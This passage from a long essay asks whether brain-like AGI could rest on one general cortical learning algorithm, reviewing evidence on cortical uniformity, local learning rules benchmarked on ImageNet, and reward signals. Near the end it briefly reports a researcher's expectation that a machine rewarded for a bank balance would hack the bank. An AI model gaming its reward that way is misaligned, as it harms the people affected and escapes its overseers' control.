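Yet their explanation of the ferret results supports Mountcastle's idea. They quote von Melchner's team, who suggested that primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". If auditory cortex could handle signals from the eyes because it already worked much like visual cortex, the two areas could share either a learning algorithm that finds patterns in whatever it receives or an inherited circuit that happens to suit both sight and sound. The altered connections are evidence for learning, but they don't show that all the useful processing was learned.

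The experiments also compare only two sensory areas, both of which analyse rapidly changing signals. They don't show that the areas involved in language or planning learn in the same way. Some evidence from people suggests that cortex can be flexible elsewhere. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they use parts of the cortex that normally handle sight. But Makin and Krakauer argue that much of the cortex already receives input from several senses, so existing connections may simply have become stronger.

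### How different are the areas?

The same jobs end up in the same places in nearly everyone's cortex, even if a general algorithm could learn any job anywhere. Cannell argues that visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and that later areas take their roles from their distance to the various inputs. This explains a consistent layout without giving each area its own algorithm. It is less clear why other areas often fail to take over after damage. Zador notes that people who lose the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex involved in recognizing faces, have permanent trouble with faces. Supporters of a general algorithm can reply that the damage destroyed what that patch had learned, and that adult cortex may be less able to learn it again.

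In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested instead that the cortex contains many kinds of elementary computation, comparable to the basic instructions of a computer chip, and that different areas combine them in different ways. They compared the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of standard blocks that engineers can connect to do different jobs. Such a chip looks uniform from a distance, but someone who understood one block wouldn't know what the whole chip did. On this view, engineers would need to find a set of computations and the rules for combining them, which might be much more to discover than one learning algorithm.

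Catalogues of cell types give some support to both sides. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic and colleagues measured which genes were active in 23,822 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, one visual and one that helps control movement, and sorted the cells into 133 types. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron were found in only one area. Excitatory neurons carry the cortex's long-distance signals, so some of these differences may reflect where the cells send their output. They could also reflect differences in how the cells compute or learn, and gene activity alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

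In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of wiring and activity in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which provides better evidence about circuits. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses tended to connect to each other, both within and between the areas they studied. Mountcastle's idea would predict a shared rule of this kind. But all the areas were visual, so the result can't show whether auditory or motor cortex follows the same rule. It also doesn't identify the learning algorithm. Artificial networks that the team trained on a simple task developed a similar pattern, which suggests that quite different ways of learning can produce it.

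Byrnes accepts that areas of the cortex differ. He cites a 2016 map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas, and notes that some parts of the primate visual cortex have more than six layers. He compares these differences to the settings of an artificial network, such as the number of units in each layer or how fast it learns. An engineer could copy many of them from the neuroscience literature without working out why they evolved. This would save a lot of work if the differences are settings, but the cell catalogues and wiring maps don't yet show that they are.

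### Animals that barely need to learn

Zador disputes that general learning explains most of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump between trees within months. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dig. Zador doubts that even a clever learning algorithm could produce such abilities so quickly.

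Zador also explains why evolution would favour inherited behaviour. Suppose two species have equal abilities as adults, but species X performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while species Y starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner. Learning becomes worthwhile when it makes the adult more capable. An animal that eats fruit could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows near its home. Zador therefore expects evolution to limit learning to what an animal needs.

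This argument is strong against an entirely blank brain but weaker against a cortex that learns from scratch. Zador compares whole animals, and an animal could be born competent because its brainstem works from the start. One of his examples is mice defending themselves against a looming shape, which could be a bird of prey. Byrnes says the mouse brainstem contains a circuit for detecting birds, wired directly to another for running away. He complains that Zador treats the brain as one thing and never considers that the cortex might learn while the brainstem mostly doesn't.

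The harder cases for Byrnes involve the cortex. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, and Zador thinks inherited circuits for faces provide a framework that learning fills in. Byrnes could say that the brainstem draws a young monkey's attention to faces and that the cortex then learns about them. Zador also points to the hippocampus, where certain cells fire when a rat is in a particular place. Young rats form a map of places from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest. They learn the map's content but seem to inherit the readiness to make one. This fits Byrnes's definition if the map is useless until the rat has explored, and Byrnes uses the hippocampus as an example of a system that needs memories before it can help.

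Zador accepts much of Mountcastle's observation. He writes that visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, and suggests that the genomic bottleneck may have favoured general wiring rules that work for several senses. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much useful structure the cortex has at the start. Inherited structure might let a brain learn from far fewer examples. An engineer who left it out of the algorithm might still get the same result with more training, if evolution provided only a head start.

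### A uniform cortex could still be complicated

If every patch of cortex ran the same algorithm, researchers would have to work out only one, but that algorithm could be very long. The processing cores on a graphics chip, for comparison, are nearly identical, but each one is a complicated piece of engineering.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, warned against expecting a simple design. He described intelligence as many subsystems that depend on one another, like organs. Removing the heart doesn't leave a slightly less capable person, because the rest of the body stops working too. Because evolution can't plan ahead, these parts had to evolve for other purposes before they could combine into general intelligence. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one principle would explain intelligence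 as a few equations explain much of physics.

His account of how evolution works is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the brain's subsystems need their own learning algorithm. Several mental abilities could come from the same kind of learning, just as several organs can grow from the same kinds of cell. He also relied on AI's record up to 2002, when projects built around one idea had mostly disappointed. That record is now poor evidence for his view, because general training methods have since succeeded at many tasks that once seemed to need separate programs.

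Byrnes expects a simple algorithm partly because people invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the problems our ancestors faced. He can imagine an algorithm getting there from general principles, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things, but he can't imagine a jumble of special-purpose tricks doing so. He also argues that some of the brain's complexity must be unnecessary for intelligence, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum.

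The invention of quantum mechanics is a good reason to think that human learning is general, but a general learning algorithm doesn't have to be short. A long program can handle unfamiliar problems if its parts work together well. The people who invented quantum mechanics also relied on language, mathematics and centuries of earlier physics. A person without a cerebellum still has a cortex, so that case shows only that the brain's whole design is larger than the part AGI needs.

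### Is the brain easier to rebuild than to understand?

Many neuroscientists expect it to take centuries to understand the human brain. Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that people could still build a brain-like machine much sooner. Engineers only need to know what a circuit achieves and why that is useful. They can then write their own program to achieve the same thing, without finding out how the cells do it.

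Byrnes gives the example of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. Biologists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it produces a rhythm, something Byrnes says he could do in one line of code. Evolved electronics can be just as hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit with only 37 logic gates. It did a job that seemed impossible with those parts, apparently by exploiting electrical effects that engineers normally try to avoid, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips.

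Byrnes is most confident about the cortex, because he thinks everything it does must help it make predictions and choose good actions. He is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, so it would be useful on balance but have no simple purpose that explains it. He even says that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons.

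One reader replied that "key operating principles" means algorithms in the human half of this comparison, but in the worm half it means the causes of everything the cells do. Byrnes then clarified that people can realistically explain how a nervous system produces a chosen set of behaviours, but not every way its design helps the animal survive. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the comparison less striking, because someone could also explain a few chosen behaviours of the worm.

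The stomach example also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A programmer needs little more than "produce a steady rhythm" to write the code, but "predict what will happen and choose good actions" states only a goal, much like Zador's one-sentence instruction to play Go as well as possible. Byrnes has good reason to think that engineers can ignore much of the brain's biology, but they would still have to find a method for reaching that goal. He calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". In his later essay, he says working out the learning parts of the brain might take five years or a hundred.

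## What rule could the synapses follow, and does it work at scale?

A brain learns mainly by changing its synapses. When someone misjudges a throw, many synapses contributed to the mistake, and some have to become stronger or weaker to improve the next throw. The credit assignment problem is working out which synapses to change and how. The one-line rule for the nine-pixel network avoided most of this problem because every weight led straight to the output, where the error was known. The problem is harder for a neuron in the middle of a network, because nobody has specified what its output should be.

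### Three neurons and one error

A chain of three neurons shows the difficulty. The input neuron has activity *x* = 1. It connects to a hidden neuron through a weight *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2, so the hidden neuron's activity is *h* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* = 2. The hidden neuron connects to the output neuron through a weight *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, so the output is *y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*h* = 1. The correct output is *t* = 2, so the error is *e* = *t* − *y* = 1.

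Backpropagation calculates how much the error would shrink if each weight rose slightly, and changes each weight in proportion. With a step size *η* of 0.1, the changes are:

change in *w*<sub>2</sub> = *η* × *e* × *h* = 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2

change in *w*<sub>1</sub> = *η* × *e* × *w*<sub>2</sub> × *x* = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

The new weights are 2.05 and 0.7, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

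The right change to the second synapse depends only on the activity of the neuron before it and the error of the neuron after it. The right change to the first synapse also depends on *w*<sub>2</sub>, the strength of the second synapse. If *w*<sub>2</sub> had been −0.5, raising *w*<sub>1</sub> would have lowered the output, so even the direction of the change depends on *w*<sub>2</sub>. In a deep network, the right change to an early synapse depends on the weights along every path from that synapse to the output.

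Backpropagation handles this by passing the error back one layer at a time. The same few lines of code work for any number of layers and take only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network. As a computer program, then, backpropagation is compact and scalable.

### Why brains probably can't run backpropagation

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues call backpropagation impossible to implement in a real brain. A chemical synapse carries signals in one direction, so the error would have to return to the hidden neuron by another route. That route would need a strength of 0.5 to match *w*<sub>2</sub> and would have to change to 0.7 at the moment *w*<sub>2</sub> did. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

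Timing is another difficulty. The change in *w*<sub>2</sub> depends on *h*, so the network has to store each neuron's activity until the error arrives. It also has to run forward and backward at separate times. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) traces these objections to a 1989 article by Francis Crick. Bartunov and colleagues add that errors in backpropagation travel back without affecting neural activity, while known feedback connections in the brain do affect it.

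They consider some other differences less serious. For example, most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, while an artificial neuron can excite some and inhibit others.

These objections rule out a literal version of backpropagation, but a brain might still approximate it. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of a cortical circuit in which separate neurons represent errors and learning is always on, so the circuit needs no separate phases or stored activities. The paper suggests measurements that could help test whether the cortex contains such circuits.

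### Learning from local activity and reward

The oldest alternative is Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. A synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

change in weight = *η* × activity before × activity after

In the three-neuron chain, both weights rise by 0.2, which happens to move the output towards 2. The target doesn't appear in the formula, so the weights would have risen just as much if the right answer had been 0. Repeating the rule also makes the weights grow indefinitely unless something limits them. Hebbian learning can find patterns in a network's input, but it can't direct an early layer towards a particular task.

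Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines the idea by accounting for which neuron fires first. In its usual form, if the sending neuron fires *s* milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by *A* × exp(−*s*/*τ*). If it fires *s* milliseconds after, the synapse weakens by *B* × exp(−*s*/*τ*). *A* and *B* set the size of the changes, and *τ* sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. Experimenters have measured such changes in real synapses, which makes this one of the best-supported rules biologically, but it still doesn't include the error.

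Reward-modulated plasticity adds a signal that reports how well things went, which a brain could broadcast as a chemical. One version gives each neuron small random jolts and keeps the changes that were followed by better results:

change in weight = *η* × (*R* − *R̄*) × *ξ* × *x* / *σ*<sup>2</sup>

*R* is the reward, *R̄* is the usual reward, *ξ* is the jolt, *σ* is the typical size of a jolt, and *x* is the activity of the sending neuron. Suppose the reward is minus half the squared error, and a jolt of 0.1 raises the hidden neuron's activity to 2.1. The output rises to 1.05 and the reward rises by about 0.049. Without using *w*<sub>2</sub>, the rule raises *w*<sub>1</sub> by 0.049, which is almost exactly the 0.05 that backpropagation would give.

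This breaks down as the network grows. If a million neurons receive jolts at once, the single reward reflects all the jolts. Assuming the neurons have similar effects, any one neuron's effect would take roughly a million trials to stand out. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, note that reward-modulated Hebbian rules have trained networks of only hundreds of units on simple cognitive tasks.

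### Sending errors back through different connections

Feedback alignment keeps backpropagation's formula but replaces *w*<sub>2</sub> on the return path with a fixed random number, *b*:

change in *w*<sub>1</sub> = *η* × *e* × *b* × *x*

If *b* is 0.3, *w*<sub>1</sub> rises by 0.03, which is too little but in the right direction. If *b* is −0.3, *w*<sub>1</sub> moves the wrong way. Surprisingly, the method often works anyway, because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. Suppose both weights in the chain start at zero and learn in very small steps. Each change in *w*<sub>1</sub> is proportional to *b*, and each change in *w*<sub>2</sub> is proportional to *w*<sub>1</sub>. It follows that

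*b* × *w*<sub>2</sub> = ½ *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>

The right-hand side can't be negative, so *w*<sub>2</sub> always has the same sign as *b*, and the error sent through *b* points the right way.

Large networks have no such guarantee. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, study a version that sends the output error straight to every hidden layer. They argue that fixed connections are too simple a substitute for the many nonlinear steps between a hidden layer and the output, and that the mismatch grows with depth. They instead give each hidden layer a small extra network that learns to predict the right answer, and use that network to translate the output error into changes for the layer.

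Other methods, such as the weight mirror, train the return connections to match the forward ones. The return connection in the chain would gradually approach 0.5 and keep following *w*<sub>2</sub> as it changed. The brain would need extra connections and a way to train them, but no synapse would have to copy another's strength instantly.

### Letting the activity settle first

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network tries to make the prediction errors small. The total for the three-neuron chain, known as the energy, is

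*F* = ½(*h* − *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*)<sup>2</sup> + ½(*y* − *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*)<sup>2</sup>

To learn, the network fixes *y* at the right answer, 2, and lets *h* move until *F* is as small as possible. The first term favours *h* = 2 and the second favours *h* = 4. They balance at *h* = 2.4, which leaves a prediction error of 0.4 at the hidden neuron and 0.8 at the output. Only then do the weights change:

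change in weight = *η* × prediction error after the synapse × activity before it

This raises *w*<sub>1</sub> by 0.04 and *w*<sub>2</sub> by 0.192, close to backpropagation's 0.05 and 0.2. Each synapse uses only information from the two neurons it connects. But while *h* is settling, the hidden neuron must receive the output's prediction error multiplied by *w*<sub>2</sub>, so the standard method still needs a matching return connection. Bartunov and colleagues also suspect any settling process would be too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

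Equilibrium propagation compares two settled states. The network first settles freely. Something then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, with strength *β*, and the network settles again:

change in weight = −(*η*/*β*) × (slope of *F* when nudged − slope of *F* when free)

The slope of *F* for a given weight is the rate at which the energy changes as that weight rises. For *F* above, each slope depends only on the activities on either side of the synapse. Nudging adds *β* times half the squared output error to *F*, and this term doesn't depend directly on the weights. With *β* = 0.01, the chain's weights rise by 0.049 and 0.198, and smaller nudges bring the changes still closer to backpropagation's. But the hidden neuron's activity moves only from 2 to 2.005, a difference that is easy to detect in a computer but could be hard to detect among noisy neurons.

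Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that it is better to let activity change substantially before the weights do than to make these methods imitate backpropagation so closely. In what they call prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into a pattern that would produce the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

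Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because of an ear injury. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, and every activity and weight starts at 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the weight of the shared connection from sight, so the expected smell falls to 0.9 even though it was correct.

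With predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at about 0.67. That would make the expected smell too weak, so the connection to smell grows stronger, and the expected smell falls only to 0.99. The expected sound also changes less, from 1 to 0.92 instead of 0.81. But for the same improvement in the sound, predictive coding lowers the expected smell less than a third as much.

In Song's simulations, this made a 15-layer image classifier learn faster and improved results when networks had to learn from one example at a time, as animals do. Backpropagation usually averages over a batch of examples before changing any weights. The team also reports that prospective configuration reproduces patterns in human and rat learning experiments that backpropagation doesn't explain. This is a good reason to take the idea seriously as a theory of the brain, but a network also has to handle difficult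 tasks.

### What happened on ImageNet

Researchers often use ImageNet to test whether a learning rule scales. It contains 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. Rules that do well on handwritten digits often fail on ImageNet.

Bartunov and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to try biologically motivated rules on ImageNet. Besides feedback alignment, they tested target propagation, which learns a second set of connections that run the network in reverse and uses them to give each layer a target activity. Both did well on digits. On ImageNet, feedback alignment was right 6.9 per cent of the time and the best version of target propagation 1.7 per cent, while backpropagation reached 28.6 per cent on the same kind of network. All these figures were low partly because the team avoided convolution, a standard method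 in which many neurons share exactly the same weights. Real synapses can't do that. The team called the results "largely negative" but thought it premature to rule the methods out.

Later methods did much better. Al Mubasher and Awad report that the weight mirror came within half a percentage point of backpropagation in 2019 on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Product feedback alignment, another way to avoid copying weights, came within 0.4 points on the smaller ResNet-18 in 2024. Because a network can learn matching weights, the need for them is no longer a strong objection to backpropagation-like learning. But these methods still send errors backwards through dedicated connections.

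Predictive coding took longer to scale. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) called scalability the field's most important open problem. Depth causes trouble because small distortions multiply from layer to layer. If each layer of a 128-layer network strengthens its signal by 10 per cent, the last layer's activity is about 200,000 times too strong. A 10 per cent loss at each layer would leave almost no signal. Deeper networks also take longer to settle.

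In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) dealt with the first problem by rescaling the connections according to the network's width and depth, but they didn't solve the settling problem. They trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the small sets of digits and clothes described earlier, and the accuracy was competitive with existing benchmarks. Much shallower networks already do well on these tasks, so the experiments show that very deep predictive coding networks can learn, but they don't show that the extra depth helps.

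Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined predictive coding and equilibrium propagation in a shallower, 10-layer convolutional network. They nudged the output once towards the right answer and once away from it, then compared the results. On full-size ImageNet, the network reached 66.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.7 per cent with backpropagation. A simpler version with only one nudge per image reached 65.3 per cent.

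The ImageNet result is the best evidence so far that a rule based on settling can handle a large task. But it doesn't show that prospective configuration scales, because Kerjan's method relies on nudges small enough for the weight changes to approximate backpropagation's. Song and colleagues consider such tiny nudges unnatural and attribute the advantages of prospective configuration to larger ones.

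Rules that send no error back have fared much worse. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) reports 26.1 per cent for SoftHebb, in which neurons compete to respond and learn, compared with 58.8 per cent for backpropagation. The paper's own method reaches 65.8 per cent on ResNet-18 by adding a global signal to a Hebbian rule, but the resulting rule is no longer purely local. The forward-forward method trains each layer to respond differently to real and false examples. A variant in *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reached 25.7 per cent.

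The table compares accuracy on full-size ImageNet. Backpropagation scores differ because the networks do, so the gap is more informative than the raw accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Backpropagation, same kind of network | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% | 28.6% | 21.7 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| SoftHebb | 26.1% | 58.8% | 32.8 | *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* |
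| Direct feedback alignment, ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 25.0 | Lin and colleagues |
| The same with small helper networks | 61.3% | 69.2% | 7.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| Hebbian rule with a global signal, ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 3.8 | *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 66.2% | 67.7% | 1.5 | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Product feedback alignment, ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% | 0.4 | Al Mubasher and Awad |
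| Weight mirror, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | 0.5 | Al Mubasher and Awad |

Lin's results call for some caution, because the team divided each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. When they split a similar network more finely, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 85.4 per cent with 4 modules to 81.5 per cent with 16. Full backpropagation reached 92.2 per cent.

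### Small tests can flatter a rule

The gap between local rules and backpropagation looks much smaller on easy tasks. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports 71.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Hebbian learning alone and 80.1 per cent with seven local rules combined. The combined result is 5.7 points below a backpropagation network of the same size, but 13 to 15 points below a well-tuned larger one. Four of the seven rules were enough to reach 79.4 per cent, so they provided nearly all the benefit.

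*Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) reports a similar 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only 40.3 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories and smaller pictures. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) describes the same decline for an earlier Hebbian method. On Tiny ImageNet, that method's five best guesses included the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network.

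*Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) presents a rule for spiking networks that meets the paper's five criteria for biological plausibility and performs about as well as backpropagation. Its hardest image test was CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, on which the backpropagation comparison network scored only 57.8 per cent. Many earlier rules also looked good on tests of this size. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) reports that an automated search produced a local rule that scored 67 per cent on a classification task, compared with 71 per cent for backpropagation.

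Researchers sometimes also test a learning rule by checking whether the networks it trains resemble brain activity. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with their method resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex more closely than networks trained with backpropagation, once both performed the task well. This is weak evidence about the brain's learning rule, because similar activity can come from a network's architecture and have little to do with how it learned. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* found that untrained networks could match activity in human visual cortex better than trained ones.

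### Growing and removing connections

All these formulas adjust the strength of existing connections, but brains also change which connections exist. A young brain makes many more synapses than it keeps, and adult brains continue to form and remove some.

Changing the wiring could store a lot of information. Specifying one target among a neuron's 100,000 nearest neighbours takes 17 bits, while recording a synapse's strength to one part in a thousand takes only 10. An algorithm that adjusts strengths but never changes the wiring may therefore leave out much of what a brain can learn. If one short algorithm wires up the brain, it must also include a rule for changing which neurons connect.

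Removing connections is easier than adding them. In the trained nine-pixel network, the centre pixel's weight is zero, so deleting that connection doesn't change the output. In larger networks, engineers can often remove connections with weights near zero and then retrain the rest to make up for the loss.

*LocalProp* (2026) tested this with a method that trains parts of a network locally. Its version of ResNet-50 started with about 20 per cent more parameters than it would have after pruning. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.8 per cent before pruning, 37.8 per cent after pruning without retraining, and 52.2 per cent after pruning with retraining. A network that started at the smaller size reached 47.7 per cent, but it was also trained without a preliminary stage, so the difference can't all be attributed to pruning.

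The CIFAR comparison is fairer because the smaller networks did have the preliminary training. Starting with a large network and pruning it still scored about 1 to 5 points higher, so a network can benefit from having more connections early on than it finally keeps. However, full backpropagation reached 76.1 per cent on ImageNet, far above any version of *LocalProp*.

Engineers also have methods that repeatedly delete weak connections and add new ones elsewhere. The usual benefit is a smaller network with similar accuracy. Adding connections is harder than removing them because a connection that doesn't exist has no activity or strength to measure. Some methods add connections at random and keep those that prove useful. Others calculate which new connection would reduce the error most, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

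### Is any known rule both compact and scalable?

Most of these rules are compact enough to write in a few lines. The networks they train need longer descriptions, because engineers choose the number of layers, the pattern of connections and the settings. Kerjan's network also depended on choosing a good nudging method and a good way to measure the error. These choices are part of the learning algorithm, so the full algorithm is longer than the formula alone, though still tiny compared with the genome.

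No known rule that is plausible for a brain has been shown to scale. Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local if it doesn't pass an error signal back through the network in any form. They found no such rule that matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet or on a large language model. Their survey also lists no full-size ImageNet result for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, but Kerjan's team had published one two months earlier. The method that team used isn't strictly local, though, because the output error spreads back through the layers as the network settles.

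Each of the most successful methods still needs something that is hard to find in a brain. The weight mirror needs dedicated error pathways, and Kerjan's method needs repeated settling, precise small nudges and matching return connections. The cortex may have a way to provide these. Researchers have overcome the weight-matching problem, which once looked fatal, so they may overcome the remaining objections too.

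Strictly local rules may also have failed partly because of how people tested them. Computer chips are designed for large batches of identical calculations, which suits backpropagation much better than scattered local updates. Bartunov and colleagues point out that these tests also leave out other things that help animals learn, such as inherited structure and several kinds of plasticity. But they also argue that the brain must have a powerful, general learning algorithm, much as Byrnes does from the fact that people invented quantum mechanics. A gap of over 30 points on ImageNet is a good reason to doubt that simple Hebbian learning is the main part of that algorithm.

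Even matching backpropagation on ImageNet wouldn't show that a rule could work in the brain. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and the human neocortex has over six million times as many synapses. The ImageNet methods that came close to backpropagation also had a correct label for every training picture, which a child doesn't have. Any rule that uses an error signal needs something in the brain or its surroundings to supply that signal.

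## How must the algorithm be coupled to senses, actions and rewards?

A learning rule changes weights in response to signals, so it does nothing by itself. Anyone who writes the brain's algorithm must also supply the parts that turn the world into signals the network can receive, turn the network's activity into actions, and score the results. If those parts turned out to be long and complicated, a short learning rule would save less work.

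### One turn of the loop

Suppose a program plays a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a ball arrives either high or low and a paddle has to meet it. For each ball position and each move, the program has a weight that stores the reward it expects. When the ball comes in high, it expects 0.5 from moving the paddle up and 0.6 from moving it down. It picks the larger number, moves down and misses. The designer has set the reward at 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for moving down changes by

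0.5 × (reward − expected reward) = 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.3

That weight falls to 0.3, so the next time the ball is high, the program moves up. It hits the ball, and the weight for moving up rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Nothing in the formula favours hitting the ball. If the designer sets the reward to 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the same first move raises the weight for moving down from 0.6 to 0.8, and the program keeps dodging the ball.

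Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by adding the reward predicted from the new situation to any reward just received, then subtracting the earlier prediction. Suppose the program predicts a reward of 0.5 as the ball leaves the far wall and 0.9 a moment later, once the paddle is lined up. No reward has arrived yet, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the move that lined up the paddle gets credit before the ball arrives. Many of the brain's dopamine neurons behave in roughly this way, firing more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse.

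A brain can also learn by predicting what it will see or hear next, because it senses the right answer a moment later. Byrnes is certain that the cortex does this. But a program that only predicts has no reason to prefer one outcome over another, such as a hit over a miss.

### The part of the brain that steers the rest

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Inherited circuits in the Steering Subsystem run some behaviours directly and send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's could run similar algorithms and still learn very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's might reward gaining status.

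This division could explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes can't wire it to the circuit that makes a mouse run from birds, because the neurons that come to represent a bird's shape differ from mouse to mouse. The mouse therefore needs a second, fixed detector. The steering part has no direct access to learned ideas such as debt or popularity, so it has to base its rewards on cruder signals.

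Byrnes also points to the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. It makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence needs the learning part of the brain to be very large. The difference between humans and frogs supports this, but the difference between humans and chimpanzees is too small to explain much of the gap in their intelligence.

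### Could engineers write their own rewards?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects engineers to work out the learning algorithm and largely ignore the rest of the brain. They would add whatever reward function was easiest and improve it by trial and error. AGI doesn't have to regulate a heartbeat or fear spiders, and existing algorithms learn chess or Go depending on the data and rewards they get.

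He thinks a few inherited signals may be essential, at least early in training. These include curiosity, a tendency to pay attention to people and their speech, and signals that help set up the learning part's architecture. Without the tendency to attend to people, a curious machine might keep studying something like the shapes of clouds instead. A speech detector is easy to build with today's tools, so he can imagine a competent researcher getting all this right after a couple of tries, but he can also imagine it being extremely hard.

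Two findings suggest that the list should be longer. Recent whole-brain atlases have found the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which suggests that the steering part contains many specialized circuits, some of which may matter for intelligence. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social ones such as learning a solution by watching somebody. If an inherited interest in other people explains that difference, then much of what distinguishes human intelligence depends on the part Byrnes would replace.

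Byrnes replies that some sociopaths understand science and language and carry out elaborate plans, though their social instincts are very unlike most people's. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't need guilt or sympathy. It is weaker evidence that a machine could be intelligent without any social instincts, because Byrnes also says that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and because they learned to speak from others.

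His optimism about rewards applies only to making a machine capable. A company could reward its machine for increasing a bank balance, and he expects this to work until the machine can hack the bank. He says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would reliably keep such a machine under control.

### Neurons in a dish that play Pong

Researchers have been connecting living neurons to artificial bodies for decades. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early cultures that controlled a simulated animal and the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. These cells presumably still have many of the brain's rules for changing synapses, so researchers can use them to see what those rules achieve with a very simple connection to the world.

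The best-known experiment is DishBrain, built at the Australian company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew mouse or human cortical neurons in a flat layer on a chip covered in electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simulated game of Pong. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, encoded its horizontal position. The team measured firing in two sets of areas they had designated as motor regions. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

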